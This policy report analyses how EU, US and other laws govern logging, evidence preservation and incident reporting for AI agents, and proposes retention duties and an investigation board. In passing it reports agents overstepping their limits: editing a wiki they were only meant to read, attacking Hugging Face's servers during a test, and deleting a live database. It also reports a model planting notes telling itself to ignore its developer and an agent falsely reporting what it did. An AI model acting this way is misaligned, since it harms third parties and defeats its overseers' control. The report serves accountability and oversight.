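Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Six months would be enough for a guesthouse owner who notices a deletion after six weeks, or for Anthropic, which took 72 days to discover its model's false murder tip.

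The Act defines a system's provider as whoever develops it and markets it under their own name. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a model it rents from OpenAI, the software firm is the provider, so Article 19 does not directly oblige OpenAI to keep the model's reasoning traces. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software firm needs to comply with the Act, and this agreement could cover the traces.

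Article 12 of the EU AI Act is vague about what a log must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those fields include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. For other systems, the log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. A company could argue that a log of times, tool calls and error messages meets this requirement, even if it omits the web pages an agent read. Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident.

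A technical standard could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025, is about logging in AI systems. But following an international standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only if the European standards bodies adopt the standard and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the logging duties, partly because of delays in preparing standards. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could therefore run for years without a legal duty to keep logs. Agents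 change often, so companies and regulators will probably argue about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

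The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

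Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a recruitment agent had rejected every applicant over 50, the provider could not experiment with the system prompt on the only copy of the agent before telling the regulator.

This protection is limited. The provider must inform the authorities of a change but does not need their permission. The rule covers the system and does not mention logs or saved memory. It applies to changes made while investigating, so a provider might argue that it does not cover a routine model update made the same week, even if the update destroys the same evidence.

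Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. This most naturally means that nobody will have to file an Article 73 report until December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply the article. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026.

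Article 55 of the EU AI Act already places a separate duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other serious harms. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

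The report must cover the chain of events and the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. This is close to what an investigator needs to tell compromise from model error. Signatories promise to keep the documentation for at least five years, but they compile it after they notice an incident, so the promise does not help if the original inputs are already gone.

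If an attacker compromised the system, older kinds of law may require a report sooner. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. Organisations normally have 72 hours under EU data protection law to report a personal data breach, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

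### What European inspectors can demand

The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, powers over systems such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model. The office can order the company to provide access to the system, explain it, and retain any data and documents the office needs to check compliance with the Act.

Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. They can also bring in independent experts. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay. Wijk and colleagues had none of these powers during their six days at OpenAI.

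The order to retain data could matter most in a dispute about the cause, because it can suspend a provider's normal deletion schedule, but it has to arrive before the data is deleted. The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, and many of the relevant logs are probably on American servers. To obtain those logs, the AI Office would have to rely on its orders and the threat of fines.

A person harmed by an AI system can file a complaint that leads the AI Office to use these powers, but has no right to see what it finds beyond any published decision. The European Union limits the use of information collected this way to the purposes of the AI Act. The accused company can get access to much of the file to defend itself.

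### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
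- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, so it could fit on one page and include no logs.

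California's SB 53 does not require developers to keep activity logs, but they must keep for five years any text they redact from their published safety documents. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state's public records law does not cover the reports, so an outsider usually cannot learn whether a company has filed one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Neither state's deadline would have started during the 72 days when Anthropic did not know about the false tip, even if the tip had been serious enough to qualify.

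Congress has not passed a comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require incident reports and outside audits.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed its agent's visa applications, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A few days later it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The White House's demand is not a statute with a defined trigger and penalty, though it may strongly influence these companies.

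Three federal agencies, NIST, the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), then published more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) One practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and another is to notify the government. According to Hoefer, the agencies also call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and a root-cause analysis. As written, this advice comes closer than either state's law to what an investigator needs.

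NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action by an agent that undermines its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The definition therefore roughly covers model error, and excludes directed use and compromise. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. But a company has to know the cause of an event to tell whether it qualifies, so a company with poor logs may be unable to do so. The agencies also define near-misses and provide channels for reporting them.

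South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. China's Cybersecurity Law has long required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs can help trace a connection, but they don't have to include the text a model received.

### Getting evidence through a damages claim

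The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some injured people a way to get evidence themselves. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose a family buys an AI assistant in 2027, it deletes all their photographs, which had no backup, and the family sues the manufacturer.

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
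2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the family shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

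These rules give a manufacturer good reason to produce any log it has but less reason to keep logs, because it must disclose only evidence at its disposal. A manufacturer that deletes all its logs after 30 days may truthfully reply that it has nothing to hand over. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by mentioning products that lack legally required logging functions, a failure that can lead to a presumption of defect. However, the AI Act's logging requirement for high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a family's photo assistant would probably never be high-risk.

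A court can use a presumption to decide who pays without establishing what happened. The family could win because the manufacturer withheld its logs, and nobody outside the company would learn whether the assistant misread a request or followed a malicious instruction in an email. An attacker's involvement would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family if a defect also contributed to the damage.

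The directive compensates people, not companies, for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for financial loss alone. It does not cover data used for professional purposes. It also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, which could exclude software like OpenClaw, on which MJ Rathbun ran.

The table compares the main regimes.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Log duty | Retention | Integrity duty | Outside access |
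|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | At least 6 months | No investigation that alters the system before informing authorities | Regulators |
| EU code, general-purpose models | The same harms, or a serious security breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Incident documentation only | At least 5 years | None for logs | AI Office |
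| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | None | 5 years for redacted text only | None | State officials |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | None | None for logs | None | State officials |
| US federal practices, voluntary | Control incident | Process still in design in October | Yes | Retain evidence | Tamper-resistant logs | Federal agencies |
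| EU liability directive | Plausible claim for damage | Set by the court | None | None | None | Claimant, through the court |

### An agent edits a stranger's website

Suppose the hotel's agent deletes the guesthouse's entry from the town wiki by mistake. An administrator restores it the next day, and nobody is hurt. The hotel and the guesthouse are in the EU, and the agent uses a leading American company's model.

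The hotel would not have to report anything under the AI Act. Editing a wiki is not one of the high-risk uses, so Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 would not apply to the agent even after 2027. The company behind the model would probably have no duty to report either, because a deleted paragraph that someone restored within a day is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. There was also no security breach, because the agent used the hotel's own account on a page that anyone could edit.

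California's and New York's laws would not apply because there was no injury, no catastrophic risk and no deception of the developer. The federal agencies say their practices may also suit organisations that deploy agents, but a clumsy edit made during an assigned task may not count as compromising a control. The liability directive would not cover the guesthouse owner's lost bookings, which are a purely financial loss, or the entry, which was business data.

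None of these laws would require anyone to preserve the evidence. The wiki would keep its edit history because wikis normally do. The provider would keep the model's inputs and outputs for as long as its policy allowed, which might be 30 days, and the hotel could delete its log that afternoon. A lawyer's letter might help, because in US federal courts, for example, a party that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. If electronic evidence is lost for good, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if the judge finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

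The answer changes somewhat if the developer itself runs the agents, as OpenAI did on DseWiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither security breaches nor serious harm, the main categories in the EU code that OpenAI has signed. OpenAI sent the Commission a report anyway, although it had no clear duty to do so. In California, reporting would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would make that judgement first, and the public might never hear of it.

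The federal definition fits this incident much better, because the agents wrote to websites they were only supposed to read, and OpenAI calls this misalignment. If the voluntary October practices had existed in May and OpenAI had followed them, it would have retained the evidence, kept tamper-resistant logs and notified the government.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI said it stayed silent about the wiki because it had treated misalignment as a research question. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) contrasts this with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI handled as a security incident and says it disclosed the next day. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already had a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. But the company had no rule for misbehaviour that did not "look like traditional security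 incidents", a phrase *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's statement.

On 5 September it promised a framework within weeks, and it kept the promise. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with reports on six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They then assign it to one of three tracks:

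- Ready for disclosure: OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- Minor investigation: it publishes within 12 business days.
- Larger investigation: it takes longer, and Fried and Sabin give no fixed limit.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if overruled.

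Complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the longest track. The wiki incident would probably have qualified, so the framework may set no firm deadline for the kind of case that prompted it. SiliconANGLE dates the first visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network to 21 June. If those visitors were staff who had found the agents, and the 12-day limit had run from then, OpenAI would have had to publish by early July, but it acknowledged the incident 76 days after those visits.

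In the six reports, OpenAI disclosed cases that no law in the table clearly required it to disclose. In one case, an unreleased model added instructions to summaries it later relied on, telling itself to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In other cases, models invented data or posted files on public websites without asking the user.

OpenAI says it observed all this behaviour in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October. Both can be true if OpenAI found the October case later by searching old records. It would then have kept those records for at least five months before finding anything wrong in them. A company that followed Anthropic's 30-day default from 2025 would have deleted them by then.

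## Which evidence requirements to add, and for whom

No current law would make anyone preserve the evidence about the guesthouse's missing wiki entry. It makes more sense for a legislature to work out the least burdensome record that would settle each kind of dispute than to require companies to log everything their AI systems do. Most of those logs would never help to settle a dispute.

The five explanations form ten pairs, and five kinds of record can separate most of them.

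| Dispute | Cheapest useful record | Duty that would secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, or any of the other four | The platform's edit history and server log | Platforms keep both for a fixed period |
| Human impersonation, or any of the three in which an AI system acted | The model's requests to use tools, with times | Providers log tool requests |
| Model error or directed use | The operator's messages, system prompt and persona file, in a copy the operator cannot alter unnoticed | Operators log instructions and deposit digests elsewhere |
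| Model error or compromise | Everything the model read, with source labels, and the model version for replay | Providers log inputs and keep old versions |
| Directed use or compromise | Login records for the session in which the order arrived | Providers log the account, device and network address |

The first row covers four of the ten pairs and takes very little extra work, because wikis normally keep an edit history. The third row has caused the most trouble. In the MJ Rathbun case, for example, outsiders have no reliable record of what the operator told the agent.

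### Log fields and the cost of storing them

The table implies a short list of mandatory fields: the instructions, everything else the model read, the tool requests and results, the login session and the model version. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers store more than this, and keep it longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account.

A narrower legal duty could apply only when an agent can change something outside its operator's own systems, for example by editing a website or sending a message. This would exclude most chatbot conversations, which contain a great deal of private text. It would also exclude cases like Gemini's threat to a student, but the recipient of a threat sees it at once and can complain before the provider's usual 30-day retention period ends.

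Storage is cheap. A provider that runs a million such sessions a day, with 200 kilobytes of text in each, would produce 200 gigabytes a day, or 36 terabytes in 180 days. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy would cost about $720 a month.

Some agents work for much longer. If the average session contained 4 megabytes, or roughly a million tokens of English, 180 days of logs would take up 720 terabytes and cost about $14,400 a month to store. Running the model would cost $3 million a month even at ten cents a session. Backups, security and staff to answer requests would probably cost more than the storage.

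The provider should save only the new text at each step, because agent software usually resends the whole conversation with each request. If a 200-kilobyte session grew evenly over 20 steps, saving every request in full would take 2.1 megabytes, more than ten times as much.

A period of 180 days would match the EU's postponed minimum of six months and leave time for harm that people discover late.

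### Freezing logs and models after a complaint

Preservation on notice requires a company to stop deleting the relevant records once someone reports a specific incident. The guesthouse owner would send the provider the page address, the account name and the time of the edit. The provider would preserve the records of the matching session and confirm that it had done so, without showing the owner the contents. A competitor could send false notices, but the provider would only have to run a search and store a little extra data for each one.

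If the owner doesn't know which provider to notify, they could send the notice to whoever runs the network address behind the edit, who could pass it on to the customer. Nearly all the suspected agent edits to DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft could have forwarded a notice long before outsiders knew that the customer was OpenAI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry, but only after the Homeland Security secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred and ordered the company to act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes these as forensic records that would help investigators determine what happened. But the bill does not define telemetry, which could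 mean performance measurements without any of the text a model read.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the attack. The obvious reply is that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, but the bill should state explicitly whether the exclusion applies in such cases.

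Keeping the exact model version takes little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Keeping hardware and software ready to run it costs more, so the provider could store the version with its settings and restart it only for an investigation. The provider should keep the version for 180 days after last using it, so that the model lasts as long as the logs it produced. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record what changed in each version, so that investigators can see whether a recent update might have introduced the fault.

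Each stored copy of a model is another that someone could steal, and restarting the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack could be dangerous. The provider should therefore encrypt old versions, keep them offline and allow only supervised replays with simulated tools.

### Digests held by someone else

A provider with a million sessions a day would produce 32 megabytes of digests (hashes) daily, at 32 bytes per session. It could send them to an outside party every hour, or combine them and send a single root hash.

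Logs that their owners cannot alter are well worth requiring for disputes about what an operator ordered. In the MJ Rathbun calculation, the clean log was about 12 times stronger as evidence if its owner could not have altered it.

When the hotel rents its model, the provider already has a copy of the conversation that the hotel cannot edit. Digests matter more when one company is both provider and operator, as OpenAI was on DseWiki, or when an operator runs its own model. The duty should therefore start with the large developers' own agents.

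### Sealed access and franker reports

Under sealed access, investigators could read the complete records in a secure setting but would publish only their findings and a description of what they had to withhold. METR and Redwood Research worked roughly this way at OpenAI, by invitation.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI has also backed mandatory independent verification in a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act. These commitments are useful, but general access for evaluators does not necessarily give anyone the right to investigate a particular incident against a company's wishes.

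If only a few people can see the evidence, someone else has to check their work. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly to an oversight body. They also warn that regulators with access to the evidence may lack the technical expertise to use it.

Every report should list the explanations its authors considered, their confidence in each, and the records they did not have. This adds almost no work. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* uses a similar format, which separates observations from inferences and lists the questions a full investigation would need to answer. In one of its cases, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it, and fabricated records. As of June 2026, the project had found no published formal investigation of any of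 its cases.

Such a format might have helped Hugging Face. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, when Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack. If it had been required to list innocent reasons why someone's agents might be in its systems, it might have thought of a test that had got out of control.

The section on missing records should also list who is likely to hold them, because one company's evidence may not be enough. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) makes this point about the Hugging Face attack.

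A first report can be incomplete for good reasons. Three days after OpenAI's admission, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner was calling for far more detail. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted a transcript and asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date. A published list of open questions would have let readers check whether that report answered them.

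Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an investigation that focuses on the model's behaviour and ignores management's decisions may give the company its defence. This is a good reason for the report to include those decisions, such as the advice from OpenAI's on-call staff that there was no need to stop the run. The model still needs just as much attention, because nobody can judge that advice without knowing what the agents were doing.

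### When the records have gone

An adverse inference is a presumption that a missing record would have counted against whoever lost it. For electronic evidence, US federal courts require proof of intent, which is hard to find when an automatic schedule deleted the record. A new rule could allow the inference whenever a company loses a record the law required it to keep and has no good explanation.

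The presumption would be more useful as an incentive than as evidence. Suppose 40% of operators who ordered a harmful act lose their logs, compared with 10% of those who did not. Lost logs are then four times as likely if the operator ordered the act, so an investigator who initially put the probability of directed use at 20% would raise it to only 50%. A court could still reasonably make the hotel pay for the guesthouse's losses, but the investigator should report that the cause is unknown.

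Companies might respond by writing less down. Ezell and colleagues caution that uncertainty about liability can discourage thorough reporting. The founder of the AI Incident Database argues, in an essay on its first eight years, that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better to solve AI's safety data problem. A presumption limited to mandatory records would remove the advantage of not keeping them. It should not apply to an engineer's voluntary analysis of what went wrong, because a company could then avoid trouble by never commissioning one.

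### Objections from privacy to private models

Privacy is the most serious objection to these requirements. An agent's log may contain its user's medical letters, and data protection law generally expects organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Limiting the duty to agents that act on outside systems would help, as would deleting the logs after 180 days unless someone had reported an incident. Even so, organisations would store messages from many people who are never involved in a dispute. That seems justified for agents that can delete the contents of a stranger's web page, but not for a chatbot that only answers questions.

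Under a zero-retention contract, the provider normally has no log. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. Alternatively, the customer could keep the log while the provider keeps only the log's digest, the time and the model version. An investigator could then check the customer's copy against the digest. The provider should add a long random value to each log before hashing it and leave that value only with the customer. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess from its digest.

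When evidence contains trade secrets, access should be granted under seal rather than refused. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from every freedom of information law. This would protect a model's design, but a person harmed by the model might never learn what the government found. A better rule would protect the records but require the government to publish its conclusion.

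Stored logs would also attract thieves, especially if they contained passwords. The logging software should remove passwords and keys before saving anything, and note that it did so. The provider should encrypt the rest and store it where its own agents cannot change it.

For a small operator, the burden of keeping logs depends mostly on the software. If the hotel's agent ran 20 sessions a day at 200 kilobytes each, 180 days of logs would take up 720 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. It would be reasonable to require the hotel to leave the software's default logging on, but not to design its own logging system.

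None of these replies works well for open-weight models that people run privately. *AI Goes Off the Grid*, by Sokhansanj, points out that such models can now run on personal computers, "invisible to regulators and stripped of safety constraints." A dishonest operator can switch off logging on their own machine, and no realistic inspection would catch this. Developers of agent software could still turn logging on by default, which would help honest operators clear themselves. The best remaining evidence would be on the platform where the agent acted.

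Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, also notes that company liability cannot reach agents with no owner, and calls for an AI credit system. But somebody usually pays for the computer an agent runs on, so many agents that seem to have no owner may have one nobody has identified.

### An investigation board for AI

Someone has to use these records to investigate incidents, and the usual model for that role is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes it as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, determines the probable cause, and recommends improvements. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* stresses that the NTSB is not a regulator and that its recommendations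 are not binding.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a similar federal body for AI in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, it could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only on clear triggers and only the incident in question, and the law would protect certain confidential information. An earlier commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking incidents if the companies had stayed silent.

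Other proposals are less ambitious or less developed. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on a bill in Congress to create a board covering both cybersecurity and AI. A separate bill, described in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran), would have developers of the most advanced models report incidents to the Commerce secretary. Those reports could supply such a board with cases.

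The Aspen Policy Academy designed an investigation process for Utah's AI office, which exempts some companies from rules while they test products. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Utah could deny an exemption to a company that refused to make the pledge, but it would have no such leverage over companies that don't seek an exemption.

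The opposition is mostly to AI regulation in general. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that senators at a September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. A board that investigates after an incident and cannot ban anything would slow developers much less than a licensing system.

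A stronger objection is that the government already has enough powers. Members of a House subcommittee suggested this on 2 December, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face attack by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, some of whom can issue subpoenas.

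But these bodies are mainly looking for violations of law or material for new legislation. Arnold and Llerena reply that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, adds that existing AI laws give governments no authority to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so they have to use powers from other laws or sue. Victims might not sue, and Hugging Face has chosen not to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to its chairman.

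An AI board would need to depart from the NTSB's model by freezing records on its first day and publishing the basic facts within weeks. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report on the Waymo incidents to take 12 to 24 months. By then, an AI provider that kept its logs for only 180 days would have deleted them. For comparison, METR and Redwood Research published their findings about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended.

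The NTSB also lets companies take part in an investigation under its supervision, but they may send only technical experts, not lawyers or insurers. This arrangement would suit AI incidents, since OpenAI's staff had to explain how its records fitted together. The encyclopedia article *National Transportation Safety Board* cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that company participation creates conflicts of interest that may sometimes threaten an investigation's integrity. Company experts should therefore explain the evidence but not choose it, and the board should set the dates.

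The board would have to choose which cases to investigate. METR, which has called for independent root-cause investigations, published a report in May documenting 44 incidents in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Nobody could spend a year investigating every such case, but a threshold of ten deaths might exclude all of them. A reasonable trigger would be unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or substantial harm whose cause the parties dispute.

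### Who should have which duties

The duties in this table reflect this report's own judgement. "Frontier developers" are companies that train the most capable models, and "deployers" are other organisations that operate or sell agents.

| Group | At all times | After notice of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Log agents that can act on outside systems, including in internal tests, for 180 days; keep each model version for 180 days after its last use; deposit digests hourly | Freeze logs and model; give investigators sealed access; publish a report with confidence, rival explanations and missing records |
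| Deployers | Leave logging on; keep instructions, settings and login records for 180 days | Freeze the records; identify the provider and the session |
| Platforms | Keep edit histories and request logs for 180 days; publish a contact for reports | Save a dated copy before removing anything; pass the notice on |
| Individuals | Nothing for private use; for agents that post publicly or contact strangers, keep the software's default log and give a contact address | Stop deleting; answer the notice |

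Internal tests belong in the first row because the Hugging Face attack began in one. The adverse inference should apply to frontier developers and larger deployers from the start, but to a small hotel only if it deleted records after receiving a notice. Platforms should save a copy of public evidence before cleaning up, because such evidence was lost after the AI Security Institute's tests.

The duties for individuals would be the hardest to enforce. MJ Rathbun's operator could have ignored all of them, and GitHub did not necessarily know who the operator was. But the agent kept running for six days, and in that time GitHub could have forwarded Scott Shambaugh's complaint to the address on the account and suspended the account if nobody replied within, say, three days.
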